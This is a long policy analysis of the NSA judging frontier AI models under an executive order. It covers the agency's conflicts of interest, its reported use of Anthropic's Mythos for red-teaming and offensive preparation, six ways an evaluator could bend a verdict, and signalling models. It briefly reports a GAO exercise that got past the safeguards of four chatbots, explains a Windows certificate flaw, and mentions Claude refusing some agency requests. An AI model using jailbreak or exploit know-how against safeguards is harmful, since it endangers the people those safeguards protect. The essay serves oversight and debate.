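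Money could also remove much of the civilian shortage. The $84 million that the Institute for Progress recommends for CAISI is less than 1% of the $9 billion for the spy agencies' chips. The comparison is rough, since the chips are for far more than testing, but it shows that the government could close the gap if it chose to. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposes an enlarged CAISI, still inside the Commerce Department, with its own high-security computing facilities. Hiring would remain hard, though the NSA also has to compete with private salaries. The Institute for Progress suggests that other agencies could lend CAISI staff as a stopgap. The NSA could lend a few of its hackers.

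Testers also lack time with the model, which has little to do with who they are. Researchers told Axios that developers now sometimes give them days instead of weeks before a release. They often share a single connection to the model with other testers and quickly reach its usage limit, while larger tests are becoming too expensive to run. The NSA may get up to 30 days under EO 14409, but only because the order asks developers for that time, and developers could give CAISI the same.

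CAISI's lack of authority is harder to fix with money. The centre seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before export controls took the model offline in June, but Transformer found that the results had little influence on what happened. Neither federal officials nor the companies have a legal duty to listen to the centre. A warning from a general who runs both the NSA and Cyber Command would be harder to ignore, which is an advantage if the warning is right.

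### Two flaws that the agencies gave up

An agency that also defends networks has to deal with the consequences if its evaluation is wrong. If the NSA underestimates a model and foreign hackers then use it against American classified systems, the NSA has to defend against them. Both agencies have also shown that they will sometimes give up a valuable flaw to improve defence.

In January 2020 the NSA told the public that it had reported a serious flaw in Windows to Microsoft. The flaw, catalogued as CVE-2020-0601, was in the way Windows checked certificates, the digital documents that vouch for the origin of a website or program. The owner of a certificate has a secret number, *d*, and a public key, *Q*. The owner calculates *Q* by multiplying an agreed starting point on a mathematical curve, *G*, by the secret number:

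*Q* = *d* × *G*

*Q* and *G* can be public because working backwards from them to *d* would take impossibly long. But Windows checked only that *Q* belonged to an authority it trusted, not that the certificate used the agreed *G*. An attacker could therefore substitute *Q* for *G* and choose 1 as the secret number, since *Q* = 1 × *Q*. Windows would then accept the attacker's signature as the trusted authority's.

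A spy could have used this flaw to pass off malicious software as a genuine update or to read some encrypted traffic. The NSA instead reported it to Microsoft, which issued a patch on January 14 and publicly credited the agency. The NSA had never before accepted such credit. Anne Neuberger, then the head of its Cybersecurity Directorate, presented the decision as part of an effort to build trust.

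The NCSC had done much the same in 2019 with a flaw known as BlueKeep, which affected a feature of older versions of Windows that lets people control a computer remotely. An attacker needed no password, and malicious code could have spread from one machine to the next without anyone clicking on anything. Microsoft feared a repeat of WannaCry, the attack that had disrupted British hospitals two years earlier. It issued patches even for versions it no longer supported, and credited the NCSC with finding the flaw.

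No law forced either agency to report its discovery, and both flaws would have been useful for espionage. These cases show that an agency with a dual mission doesn't always put attack first. They don't show how often it puts defence first, because the public almost never hears about the flaws an agency keeps to itself. The NSA also had a strong interest of its own in getting the certificate flaw fixed, since it affected Windows 10, which the American armed forces had adopted. The router in the hospitals would be a harder test of its priorities.

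### The TRAINS taskforce

The United States already has an arrangement that uses the NSA's skills without putting the agency in charge. In November 2024 the Commerce Department set up the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce to coordinate the government's research on dangerous abilities in AI models. The US AI Safety Institute, which later became CAISI, chaired it. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists the first members, including the NSA, CISA, the National Institutes of Health, and the Department of Energy and ten of its laboratories. By May 2026 more than ten agencies were taking part.

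The members pool their expertise and equipment to develop new tests, assess risks and run exercises in which staff play the attacker. In a cyber test, the NSA might identify which parts of an imitation hospital network are too easy to attack, CISA might explain how real hospitals are defended, and CAISI might work out how to get the best performance from the model. Biologists and nuclear scientists can do the same in their own fields, where the NSA has little to offer.

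NIST's announcement doesn't specify what happens when members disagree about a result, and an intelligence agency can always withhold what it knows. TRAINS nonetheless shows that the NSA can contribute to a test under a civilian chair. EO 14409 reversed this relationship for cyber testing by having the NSA's director make the determination. The cooperation between the NSA and CAISI that the Office of Senator Budd requested in June would be closer to the TRAINS arrangement.

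### Taking part in the test and giving the verdict

These arguments support giving the agencies a part in testing, but they aren't enough to justify letting the agencies decide whether a model is too dangerous to release. For the exploit that works one time in five, a hacker from the NSA can report that a spy would not use it, an intelligence analyst can report that a hostile service lacks it, and an engineer from CAISI can report that a better set-up would double its success rate. The decision on release also requires weighing the harm to hospitals if criminals get the model against the harm if the people who repair routers have to wait for it, and skill at breaking into networks doesn't make anyone a better judge of that.

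There are two other possible arguments for choosing the NSA, but both also allow for a judge from outside it. The first is that the evidence is too secret to leave the agency. That calls for a judge with a security clearance, and one candidate is the director of CISA, who already works on the classified benchmark. The second is that somebody has to decide quickly and with enough authority for others to listen. The president can give that authority to whomever he chooses, as he did with the director of the NSA.

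A better argument is that a judge who does not understand the evidence will approve whatever the experts recommend. If CAISI or CISA had the final word but too few people to check the NSA's work, the NSA would in effect still decide the verdict and would be harder to hold responsible for it. An independent verdict therefore requires civilian testers who can repeat the important parts of a test and challenge the NSA's reading of the results.

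## What do the agencies themselves want from the models they test?

The NSA's director judges AI models under EO 14409, but his agency also uses them. The agency is a customer when it obtains a model from a developer. It becomes an operator when its staff use the model for real work, such as defending a network, breaking into one or sorting intercepted messages. The NSA publicly says it wants more AI models, but nearly everything the public knows about how it uses any particular model comes from anonymous sources who spoke to reporters about Anthropic's Mythos.

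### Mythos on American networks

Anthropic first gave Mythos Preview, the version it released in April, to about 40 organisations and named only 12 of them. Mitchell reported on April 19, citing two unnamed sources, that the NSA was also using the model. Anthropic and the Pentagon declined to comment, and the NSA did not respond. Reuters could not immediately verify the report, according to The Indian Express' *US security agency is using Anthropic’s Mythos despite blacklist*.

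Mitchell wrote that it was unclear what the NSA was doing with Mythos. Most other organisations with access were scanning their own systems for flaws. The NSA may well have been doing the same, but Mitchell did not attribute that claim to either source. TechRepublic's *Anthropic’s Mythos AI Reportedly Enters NSA Offensive Cyber Planning* later said that the agency began with its own systems, then looked for vulnerabilities in Microsoft's, and then started to explore offensive operations.

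Stronger evidence of defensive use emerged by accident. At a Senate hearing on June 11, Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Intelligence Committee, said General Rudd had told him that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours. A US official then told The Economist's defence editor that Warner had misunderstood. Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* reports that the official described the work as red-teaming, in which authorised testers attack a system so that its owner can fix the weaknesses they find. AP's account of the test also relied on a single unnamed official. The Next Web (2026) notes that nobody claimed the test had compromised a real system.

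Warner's claim and the correction are both second-hand and differ on how much Mythos achieved, but both describe American officials using it to test the security of classified American networks. This is the best-supported part of the story. It is also the least troubling, because defenders want to fix the vulnerabilities they find in their own networks.

### Mythos on foreign networks

In the first week of June, the Financial Times reported that the NSA was using Mythos for offensive cyber operations and that Anthropic had placed about six engineers inside the agency. According to TechSpot, the engineers were guiding the agency's use of the model and customising it for particular tasks. The NSA would neither confirm nor deny the report, and Anthropic did not comment.

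Other outlets' summaries of the article vary in the strength of their claims. The Decoder's headline, *Anthropic's Mythos model is reportedly powering NSA offensive cyber ops*, is confident, but its text says only that Mythos "could be used" to break into networks in China or Iran. TechSpot attributes this remark to one person close to the arrangement, while *Anthropic Deploys Engineers to Support NSA Use of Mythos* (Paganini, 2026) attributes it to two. Both say it was unclear whether the engineers were helping with live operations. On this evidence, the NSA was at least preparing Mythos for offensive work, but nobody has shown that the agency used the model to break into a foreign network.

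According to Mediafax's *Modelul AI care îngrijorează guvernele ajunge în mâinile serviciilor SUA*, a source close to Anthropic defended the arrangement by arguing that the United States needs offensive abilities of this kind to strengthen its defences, since its adversaries may build similar tools. If so, that is a reason for the NSA to have the model, but it has no bearing on whether the NSA should also judge who else may have it.

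In August The New York Times gave a more detailed account, which Defense One summarised. Current and former officials told the newspaper that the NSA was experimentally using versions of Mythos to test the defences of US military networks and to evaluate how well the model could identify weaknesses in networks belonging to China, Russia, North Korea and Iran.

The second purpose mixes testing with operating. Suppose the NSA wants to know whether Mythos can find a way through the foreign ministry's router. If the agency tries the model on the real router, or on an accurate copy, a successful test produces both a score and a way into the ministry. An intelligence agency has every reason to keep that way in, while an organization that only evaluates models could discard it.

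The two newspapers' accounts, published two months apart, both describe an interest in foreign networks. This makes each account more credible, though the same people may have spoken to both papers.

### What happened when the government restricted Mythos 5?

Mythos 5, a later version, was one of the two models the Commerce Department placed under export controls on June 12. Later that month, Defense One reported that parts of the NSA had lost access to it. One of its two anonymous sources said some analysts had received notice on a Friday. The other said the agency might still be able to use earlier versions under older arrangements.

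The official who corrected Warner added that the NSA's red teams had lost access to Mythos because their authority to use it came through Project Glasswing, Anthropic's early-access programme for selected organisations. Near the end of June, the Commerce Department let certain "trusted partners" use Mythos 5 again. GovCon Wire reported that the department did not disclose how many partners there were or how it chose them, so it is unclear when the NSA's analysts got the model back. The department lifted the controls on June 30.

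The NSA learned that another department's decision could end its access to a model. As a customer, it would prefer restrictions that don't affect its own access, even if others would be safer for everyone else.

### "All the models"

Officials' public statements are more general but much stronger evidence. In late August the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, told a conference, "We want access to all the models." Defense One describes an aggressive effort to obtain and deploy the technology. Kosiba promised that people would "double-, triple-check" the agency's use of AI for compliance with the law, which addresses concerns about surveillance but not about the agency's neutrality in evaluating models.

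Kosiba's wish is ambiguous because the NSA could want the same thing as an evaluator of models or as a user of them. The agency needs access to many models to grade them consistently, and Kosiba was speaking as it prepared to carry out EO 14409. But he also said that the agency was "going to take advantage of" the access, which suggests using the models as well as grading them. If a developer lends the government an unreleased model for grading, the log of users that officials reportedly keep could show whether anyone outside the testing team has used it.

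David Imbordino, the head of the NSA's Cybersecurity Directorate, was more specific at a conference in September. According to Defense One's *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves* (2026), he said the agency was looking at how AI could help it sort far more of the data it collects, including intercepted foreign communications. Work that now takes days or weeks would go much faster. This is the clearest statement on the record of what the NSA wants as an operator, and it has nothing to do with hacking. The agency would want a model that was excellent at summarising intercepts even if it was poor at writing exploits.

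The agency is also under orders to adopt AI quickly. Within a week of signing EO 14409, President Trump issued a national security memorandum on AI (DiMolfetta, *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI*, June 8, 2026). In it, he told defence and intelligence agencies to form "deep, proactive partnerships" with AI companies and to give their staff the most advanced models without delay. He also told them to protect frontier models, and the data centres that run them, from foreign adversaries.

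The president made the NSA's director responsible for identifying dangerous models and, in the same month, told the agency to acquire the best models as fast as it could. These are likely to be the same models. The memorandum contains one partial remedy, which is to buy from several suppliers. An agency with four suppliers can risk offending one of them, although it would still depend on the industry as a whole.

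### The task force for classified networks

After Anthropic released Mythos, General Rudd, who leads both Cyber Command and the NSA, announced in an internal email that he was setting up a task force to bring commercial AI models onto the most highly classified networks of the Pentagon and the NSA. Politico reported this, citing three people familiar with the effort, and The Decoder relayed its account. A Cyber Command officer leads the task force, and most of its technical expertise comes from the NSA's centre for protecting AI systems, formerly called the AI Security Center.

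The task force has to work out how to install the models safely, which is a different question from whether a developer can safely release them. A model might be harmless when a few hundred cleared analysts use it on a sealed network but dangerous when anyone can buy access. Both questions require specialists who understand how AI models behave and fail, and the NSA has a limited number of them. There is no public account of whether it uses the same people for both. If it does, they will split their time between making a model useful to Cyber Command and judging whether it is too dangerous for others.

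### Punishing a supplier while depending on it

The NSA obtained Mythos while its parent department, the Pentagon, was trying to drop Anthropic as a supplier. The Pentagon had demanded the right to use the company's Claude models for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic insisted on exceptions for mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, and the talks broke down. Harris and Cho recount in *US Federal Government And Anthropic* that Trump told federal agencies on February 27 to stop using Anthropic's technology. The same day, Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, announced that he would have the company designated a supply-chain risk. This label allows the Pentagon to keep a company's products out of its own systems and its contractors' work.

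By mid-April, officials were nonetheless negotiating to bring Mythos into the government, according to Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026). The first report that the NSA already had the model came days later. The Decoder says the ban exempted the NSA's supply of the model, and Defense One reports that the agency had "carveouts" but doesn't give their terms.

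Two courts have ruled on the dispute, with opposite results. In August a court in California ruled that one version of the designation unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for speaking publicly about AI policy. In September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld another version by two votes to one. Anthropic had challenged that ruling but was still subject to it in mid-November, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

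The evidence that persuaded the appeals court also shows what the Pentagon wants from a model. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and that Anthropic had objected that a possible operation would breach its terms of use. The Pentagon feared that lives could be lost if a model refused to cooperate during an operation. Commanders understandably want a tool that does what they ask, but someone assessing the same model's danger to the public might count its refusals in its favour.

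In October, 17 former national security officials asked the appeals court to reconsider. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reports that they called the process a sham and cited the Pentagon's continuing interest in Mythos as an example of what could be lost by excluding Anthropic.

Hegseth, not Rudd, made the designation, and no public evidence links it to the NSA's grading of models. But the NSA is part of Hegseth's department, and a developer that has seen the department penalise one supplier over its terms of use may hesitate to dispute an NSA verdict.

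### Judge and customer

An agency can be a customer for a model and still judge it well. An army that tests rifles before buying them has good reason to test them honestly, because its own soldiers will suffer if a bad rifle passes. The NSA likewise needs to know what a model can really do before relying on it. The problem arises because the verdict under EO 14409 is about other people's access to the model, whereas the army does not decide whether anyone else may buy the rifle.

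An agency that uses a model may want to stay on good terms with an important supplier, but it may also gain when fewer people use the model. Large AI models run on scarce chips, so each new user of a popular model competes with the existing ones for computing power. The NSA was already using Mythos when the White House rejected Anthropic's plan in the spring to give about 70 more companies access, The Wall Street Journal reported. The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access* says that the model's hacking ability raised security concerns, and that officials also believed Anthropic had less computing capacity than its competitors.

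If the officials feared slower service for the government, the government's interest as a customer helped keep a defensive tool from companies that wanted it. The maker of the hospitals' router could have been one of those companies. However, the White House made this decision, and the reporting does not suggest that the NSA asked for it. Anthropic later expanded the programme to roughly 150 organisations after weeks of work with the government and others.

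Buying a model can also let the NSA grade it without the developer's cooperation. Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, warned in a post on X that a company can refuse to hand over a model but cannot refuse the designation. He said the NSA makes that decision "through a classified benchmark you can't see or contest" (Breaking Defense, 2026). An agency that had bought the model could run the benchmark on it unless the contract forbade this. Without such a clause, a developer who wanted to avoid the test would also have to refuse the sale.

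The NSA's early access also weakens CISA, which is supposed to advise the evaluator. Mitchell reported that in April, when the NSA was already using Mythos, CISA had received only a briefing on it from Anthropic. CISA would struggle to challenge the NSA's view of a model that CISA had not tried.

### Judge and operator

The conflict between evaluating a model and using it in operations is more serious, but it depends on the operation. The NSA's red teams use Mythos to find weaknesses in American networks, and many of those weaknesses are in commercial software. If the software's makers have the same model, they may fix the flaws sooner, which would make those networks safer. A defensive operator therefore usually benefits when other defenders get the model.

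Wider access to a model can hurt an agency's offensive operators. If the NSA's hackers are using a model to break into a foreign ministry through a flaw in its router, they will lose their way in when the router's maker uses the same model to find and patch the flaw. They would also prefer that the ministry's own technicians not have the model. The director who supervises those hackers also decides whether the model is dangerous enough to be covered, and his decision can affect who gets it and when.

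The evidence about Mythos is weakest on this point. The reports of offensive use rely entirely on unnamed sources, and none shows that a live operation took place. But the conflict of interest exists even without those reports, because breaking into foreign networks is part of the NSA's official work and the president has told the agency to equip its staff with the best models. The reports matter mainly because they suggest that the agency has begun to bring AI into that work.

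By contrast, the NSA mostly wants the same things from a model as a customer and as an operator, because it buys models for its staff to use. In both roles, its disagreements are with the supplier, over price, reliability and terms of use.

Rudd is responsible for all three roles. In written answers to the Senate Intelligence Committee (2026) before his confirmation, he promised to maintain "a strategic balance between the distinct roles" that he would hold at the NSA and Cyber Command. Trump added the role of judging models five months later. Balance is a sensible aim when a commander divides staff and money between missions, but it is the wrong aim when he judges a model, because his verdict should not depend on what his own hackers need.

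## How could an interest in attack bend a verdict on an AI model?

The NSA's hackers could gain from a verdict that is too lenient or too severe, depending on the model. A lenient verdict helps them keep using a model as a tool. A recently departed senior official told The Philadelphia Inquirer that cutting off the use of Mythos under the government's ban on Anthropic would have amounted to "unilateral disarmament". Someone who thinks this about a model has a reason not to call it dangerous, because the government may then restrict it. A lenient verdict can also help hide the agency's methods. If a model breaks into routers the same way the agency does, a prominent warning would prompt the router makers to block that method.

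An agency can also gain from judging a model dangerous. Alarming results help it ask for money. If the resulting restrictions exempted the agency, it could use a model that the foreign ministry's technicians and the router's maker could not.

The two interests pull verdicts in opposite directions, so a critic who checked only the average leniency of the NSA's verdicts might find nothing wrong even if several were biased. It makes more sense to follow a single evaluation from start to finish. Either interest could bias it at six or more points.

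### Route 1: the choice of tasks

In a hypothetical case, the secret benchmark has 40 tasks, and a model becomes covered if it solves at least 22 of them (55%). A new model solves 24. But ten of the tasks imitate methods that the NSA's own hackers use, and the model solved nine of those. Someone at the agency argues for leaving the ten out, because anyone who reads the test could learn the methods.

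| Tasks | Number | Solved | Score | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole benchmark | 40 | 24 | 60% | Covered |
| Tasks that mirror the agency's methods | 10 | 9 | 90% | |
| Tasks that remain | 30 | 15 | 50% | Not covered |

Nobody has lied, and the person who asked for the change may not have thought about the verdict. Protecting methods is part of the agency's job. But the agency has cleared a model that is probably more dangerous than its original score of 60% suggests, because the model did best on the methods that professionals use.

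Removing tasks after the test would leave a gap between the original task list and the list behind the final score. Treasury and CISA help to build the benchmark, so their staff should know that it had 40 tasks and could ask about the missing ten. If someone had removed ten tasks at random, the chance that the model had solved nine or more of them would be only about 3%. Removing that many solved tasks would need an explanation, but a wish to protect methods would explain it just as well as a wish to clear the model.

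A narrow verdict can also flip by chance. A model with a 60% chance of solving each task would solve fewer than 22 of the 40 about one time in five, so a reversal on a second run proves nothing by itself.

The White House order directs the three agencies to "develop and maintain" the benchmark, and they will have to replace tasks that become too easy for new models or whose answers leak. An evaluator who wanted a severe verdict could choose replacements that use old, undefended software, which almost any new model can break. The best protection is to record each change and the reason for it before anyone tests the next model.

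### Route 2: the threshold

The director could keep all 40 tasks and still clear the same model by raising the threshold to 65%, or flag a weaker model by lowering it.

A threshold expresses how much risk to accept, which no test result can settle. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) takes this point from Chauncey Starr, an engineer who helped found nuclear risk analysis. Starr thought that in a democracy, technical experts should measure risks and society's decision makers should decide which are tolerable. For nuclear power he proposed an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people, roughly the level of risk that people accept in everyday life. Anyone could debate that limit because it was stated in deaths, whereas a score of 55% on secret tasks means little until someone works out what a model with that score could do to, for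 example, a hospital.

Khlaaf and Myers West write mainly about AI companies, which they accuse of lowering safety standards to speed up the military's adoption of AI. They object to letting people with a stake in adoption decide how much risk is acceptable, and a spy agency that buys models has such a stake too. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), EO 14409 lets the NSA's director both set the standard and judge models by it, with no qualified outsider to catch his mistakes.

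The risk is greatest when the director chooses the threshold after seeing scores. If he knows that a model his staff admire scored 60%, he can find sincere reasons to set the threshold at 65%. The dates of the scores and the threshold change would reveal this, especially if the change came soon after an important result and nobody recorded why. But a threshold can also rise for a good reason. As capable models spread, attackers can get help elsewhere, so one more model that scores 60% adds less danger than the first one did.

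### Route 3: the effort to draw out the model's ability

Testers find out what a model can do by giving it tools, time and repeated attempts. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of solving each task on any one attempt. With one attempt per task, it will solve about 12 of the 40. With three attempts, its chance of solving each task at least once rises to 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%, and it will solve about 26. So a tester who stops after one attempt per task clears the model, while one who allows three finds that it is covered.

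Putting less effort into testing a model lowers its score, so this mostly makes the verdict more lenient. A tester who wanted the model to look more dangerous would have to do something more conspicuous, such as giving it hints or helping it over a difficult step. The agency might be tempted to put in less effort when it already relies on the model or wants to stay on good terms with the supplier.

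Logs of attempts, computing costs and staff hours could show whether the agency puts less effort into testing models it uses itself. Even so, this kind of bias is probably the hardest to detect, because nobody has to record a test they didn't run. Neutral testers also regularly test too little, since developers often give them only a few days with a model. The most reliable check is for another team to test the same model and try harder. If its score is much higher, the first team missed something, but the score won't show whether that team was biased or short of time.

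### Route 4: what the agency reports, and to whom

The wording of a finding can change how capable a model sounds. Senator Warner claimed that Mythos "broke into" classified systems. An unnamed official told the Associated Press that the model had identified certain vulnerabilities within hours, which did not mean that it could exploit them in that time (*Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*, 2026). An official who wanted money for defence would choose Warner's wording, and one who wanted to keep the model in service the unnamed official's. There is no evidence that anyone slanted the account on purpose, and a misunderstanding would explain the difference.

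An agency can bend a verdict this way without saying anything false. It could describe the worst result to the congressional committee that sets its budget and the average result to the public. It could omit the router's flaw from its report to the router's maker, particularly if its hackers want to keep using it. EO 14409 leaves room for such choices because it asks for results to go to developers and researchers only "as appropriate".

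Someone has to read both the secret and the public report of the same test to find signs that an interest in attack bent the verdict. A member of Congress with access to secret briefings could compare them with the agency's public statements. Outsiders have had less to compare since CAISI stopped publishing its own assessments.

### Route 5: timing

In the weeks before a developer shares a covered model with its trusted partners, the agency may have access to the model when a router's maker does not. If the agency's hackers can use the model too, they would gain from a slow evaluation, because each extra day gives them more time to find ways into foreign networks before anyone patches the flaws.

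Whether an agency's offensive staff can use a model borrowed for testing depends on conditions that the public hasn't seen. The order makes the government's access subject to appropriate "use, and nondisclosure requirements", among others, so the framework could restrict the model to the testers. The order also limits the delay to 30 days.

The agency might instead want to delay an unfavorable verdict. If it has already installed a model and fears losing it, it could wait until so many businesses depend on the model that restricting it has become impractical.

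In either case, the dates of the last test and the verdict would show the delay, and the user log would show who had the model in between. A single slow verdict could simply mean that the model was hard to test, but a pattern of the most useful models always taking longest would be harder to explain.

### Route 6: advice on safeguards

A developer that learns its model is dangerous will want to know how to make it safer. EO 14409 doesn't cover such advice, but the people who ran the tests are natural advisers. They might recommend that the public version refuse questions about routers while the agency's own version answers them. That would stop some criminals, but it would also stop the router's maker, who needs to ask the same questions to find and fix flaws.

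The agency could also advise against a safeguard that would hinder the agency's own work, such as the kind of limit on military use that set off the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic.

Comparing the advice with the test results would expose both kinds of bias. If a model is mediocre at writing fraudulent emails and excellent at breaking into routers, advice that covers only the emails is odd. Another check is whether the agency wants the same safeguards on its own copy of the model. It may have good reasons for wanting fewer, since its analysts have security clearances and supervisors, but it should be able to explain them.

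### What can an official learn from an adviser with an interest?

Officials who know about these routes will not take the agency's word at face value. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, studied how much information an expert can still convey to a decision maker when their interests differ.

Suppose that a model's risk is a number between 0 (harmless) and 1 (disastrous), with every value equally likely. The expert knows the number, but the White House official who must decide how strictly to respond does not. Her response is also on a scale from 0 to 1, and she wants it to equal the risk. Her loss is the square of the gap between them, so large errors are far worse for her than small ones. The expert wants her response to be 0.1 lower than the risk, perhaps because strict rules would deprive his agency of a tool. He can tell her anything, and she can't check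 whether it is true.

If the official believed exact numbers, the expert would subtract 0.1 from each. She knows this, so she would add 0.1 back, and he would then subtract 0.2. Exact numbers would soon be useless to her. But a vague message such as "low" or "high" can still be informative, because her responses to the two are so far apart that a lie would usually move her further than he wants.

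With a bias of 0.1, the expert can credibly convey only whether the risk is below or above 0.7. When he says "low", the official knows only that the risk is between 0 and 0.7, so she responds with the average, 0.35. When he says "high", she responds with 0.85. At a risk of exactly 0.7, the expert wants a response of 0.6, halfway between the two, so he doesn't mind which message he sends. At 0.65 he wants 0.55, which is closer to 0.35, so he truthfully says "low". At 0.75 he wants 0.65, which is closer to 0.85, so he truthfully says "high".

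An even split at 0.5 would fail. The responses would be 0.25 and 0.75. At a risk of 0.55, the expert would want a response of 0.45. This is closer to 0.25 than to 0.75, so he would say "low" when he should say "high".

For a bias of *b*, the two-message split has to be at

0.5 + 2*b*

which gives 0.7 when *b* is 0.1. Three messages do not fit. Each range of risk has to be shorter than the one below it by 4*b*, which is 0.4 here, and three such ranges would need a scale longer than 1. As the bias grows, "low" covers more and more of the scale. At a bias of 0.25 the split reaches 1, the expert says "low" whatever he has seen, and the official learns nothing.

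The official knows about the bias and allows for it, so she is not misled on average. When she hears "low" and responds with 0.35, her response is too strict about as often as it is too lenient. But she loses detail, because a harmless model and one with a risk of 0.65 get the same response. If the expert instead wanted a stricter response than she does, the split would be at 0.3 and "high" would be the vague verdict.

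### Is it better to trust the expert anyway?

A trusting official believes the expert's number, so her response is 0.1 too low almost every time. Her errors always favour him, and she never finds out. But in this example she still comes closer to the truth than her sceptical colleague.

| What the official does | Her response | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Sees the evidence herself | Equal to the risk | 0 |
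| Believes the expert, or lets him decide | 0.1 too low | About 0.01 |
| Allows for the expert's bias | 0.35 or 0.85 | About 0.03 |
| Ignores the expert | 0.5 | About 0.08 |

This is a serious argument for the arrangement in EO 14409, where the NSA's director makes the determination instead of advising someone else. If his bias is small and nobody else can read the evidence, letting him decide may produce better decisions than having an uninformed official question him. In this example, once the bias passes about 0.3, the official would do better to ignore him than to let him decide.

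The averages also don't show who is harmed by the errors. If the response is always slightly too lenient, the hospitals always bear the extra risk, whereas the sceptical official errs in both directions. Both officials do worse than one who can see the evidence.

The expert also has a reason to want her to know the exact risk, because her responses would then be closer, on average, to what he wants. The average squared gap between her response and the one he wants is about 0.04 when she allows for his bias and 0.01 when she knows the exact risk. An agency with a modest bias would therefore gain from an outside check that made its results believable.

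### Evidence that an agency can withhold but not fake

The official's trouble comes from having only the expert's word. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts this situation with an approach that the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom began in 1981, in which an expert may withhold evidence but cannot lie about it. For example, the expert might have a signed score sheet that he can either show or keep private.

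Suppose the official knows the sheet exists and that the score can be anything from 0 to 100, with higher scores meaning more danger. The expert wants the model to look as safe as possible. If he says nothing, she will assume an average score of 50, so he will show her any score below that. She can then work out that silence means a score between 50 and 100, with an average of 75, so he will want to show her a 60 as well. The same reasoning repeats until he would show her every score except 100, which she can infer from his silence.

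This reasoning fails when results are classified. Outsiders may not know that a test took place or how many tasks it had, so they can't tell that something is missing. They also can't inspect a secret score sheet as evidence. Above all, the law forbids an agency to reveal classified results whether they are good or bad, so nobody can conclude from its silence that the model is dangerous.

The reasoning can still work among officials with the right clearances. The director of CISA knows what is in the benchmark because CISA helps build it. If a report covered only 30 of the 40 tasks, the director could ask for the results of the other ten and treat a refusal as a bad sign. But CISA would need a right to see the complete results, and EO 14409 gives it only a right to be consulted.

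Secrecy can also be partial. In the spring of 2026, the Government Accountability Office (GAO) secretly tested whether Claude, Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT would help someone plan an attack. According to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026), investigators got past the safeguards of all four in less than 12 hours of testing. The GAO published its conclusions but withheld its prompts and methods.

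The companies could therefore respond. Anthropic objected that there had been too few trials for statistical significance and that the results did not support comparisons between the products, and the GAO agreed. OpenAI asked where some details of the plans had come from, because the investigators had also used outside sources and their own experience. Challenges like these could uncover a biased verdict, and the companies could make them without the GAO revealing how to repeat the attacks. An intelligence agency that built a benchmark on its own methods would have to hide more, but it could still publish the number of tasks, the number of attempts and the final score.

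### How far do the models apply?

Both models simplify a good deal. The bias of 0.1 is made up, and nobody has measured the NSA's. Sobel and Crawford's official also knows which way her expert leans, whereas the NSA could lean either way depending on the AI model. An official who can't tell whether the NSA wants to keep a tool or stop others from having one doesn't know which of its messages to discount.

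Real advisers can also lose their jobs or be prosecuted for misleading Congress, and an agency that gives bad advice this year will find it harder to persuade people next year. These risks should make the NSA's advice more informative than the simple model predicts. They do less to prevent bias in how much effort goes into a test, because a tester who stops early hasn't told a lie.

*Cheap Talk With Two-Sided Private Information* (Moreno de Barreda, 2010) gives the official in the model some information of her own and finds that the expert's messages may then become less informative. If CISA ran a few rough tests, the NSA might therefore tell it less. Whether CISA ended up better informed would depend on how good its own results were. This is a reason to give civilian testers enough staff and access to test properly, because with token testing CISA might lose more information from the NSA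 than it gains from the tests.

### Does the public record show a bent verdict?

No biased verdict on an AI model is publicly known, either under EO 14409 or before it, and even the order's critics do not claim to have found one. Hickok objects to the lack of outside oversight, and the Federation of American Scientists to the concentration of authority. *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* (Hale, 2026) reports on a lawsuit over the secret framework and the allegation that secrecy could be hiding manipulation and corruption. That allegation is a reason to ask for the documents, but it is not evidence of what they contain.

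We can learn little about whether the NSA is neutral from the lack of public evidence of bias, because the public would probably see the same thing either way. Most signs of bias would be in task lists, test logs and secret reports that outsiders can't read, and no verdict on a named model under the order is public. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, notes that even the range of models the framework covers is unclear.

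The framework's exclusion of open-weight models has a simpler explanation than an interest in attack: a government cannot recall a model that anyone can download. White House officials announced the exclusion, and the agency has no obvious interest in it. It is one of two decisions from the summer that might look like effects of an interest in attack, because it limits what the government tests, somewhat as dropping ten tasks would.

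Anthropic said that the government's security concern did not justify the export controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5. More than 100 cybersecurity specialists wrote that the Mythos models were "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good", according to the Associated Press. If they were right, the controls kept a useful tool from defenders and did little to hinder attackers. However, many of the signatories used such models in their work and so had an interest of their own. Harris and Cho attribute the controls to the Commerce Department, so even if the controls were proven to be a mistake, they would not be an example of the NSA's bias.

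The NSA came closest to a public verdict on December 2, 2026, when it, CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director announced that AI companies had made discoveries affecting the security of some encryption now in use. They said the discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat to that cryptography" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). The agencies did not say which systems were affected.

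A suspicious reader could see Route 4 here. An agency that reads other people's messages might want those people to keep using weak encryption, and the public heard that there was no immediate danger. On the same day, the NSA urged the operators of the government's most sensitive networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to encryption that should withstand future quantum computers.

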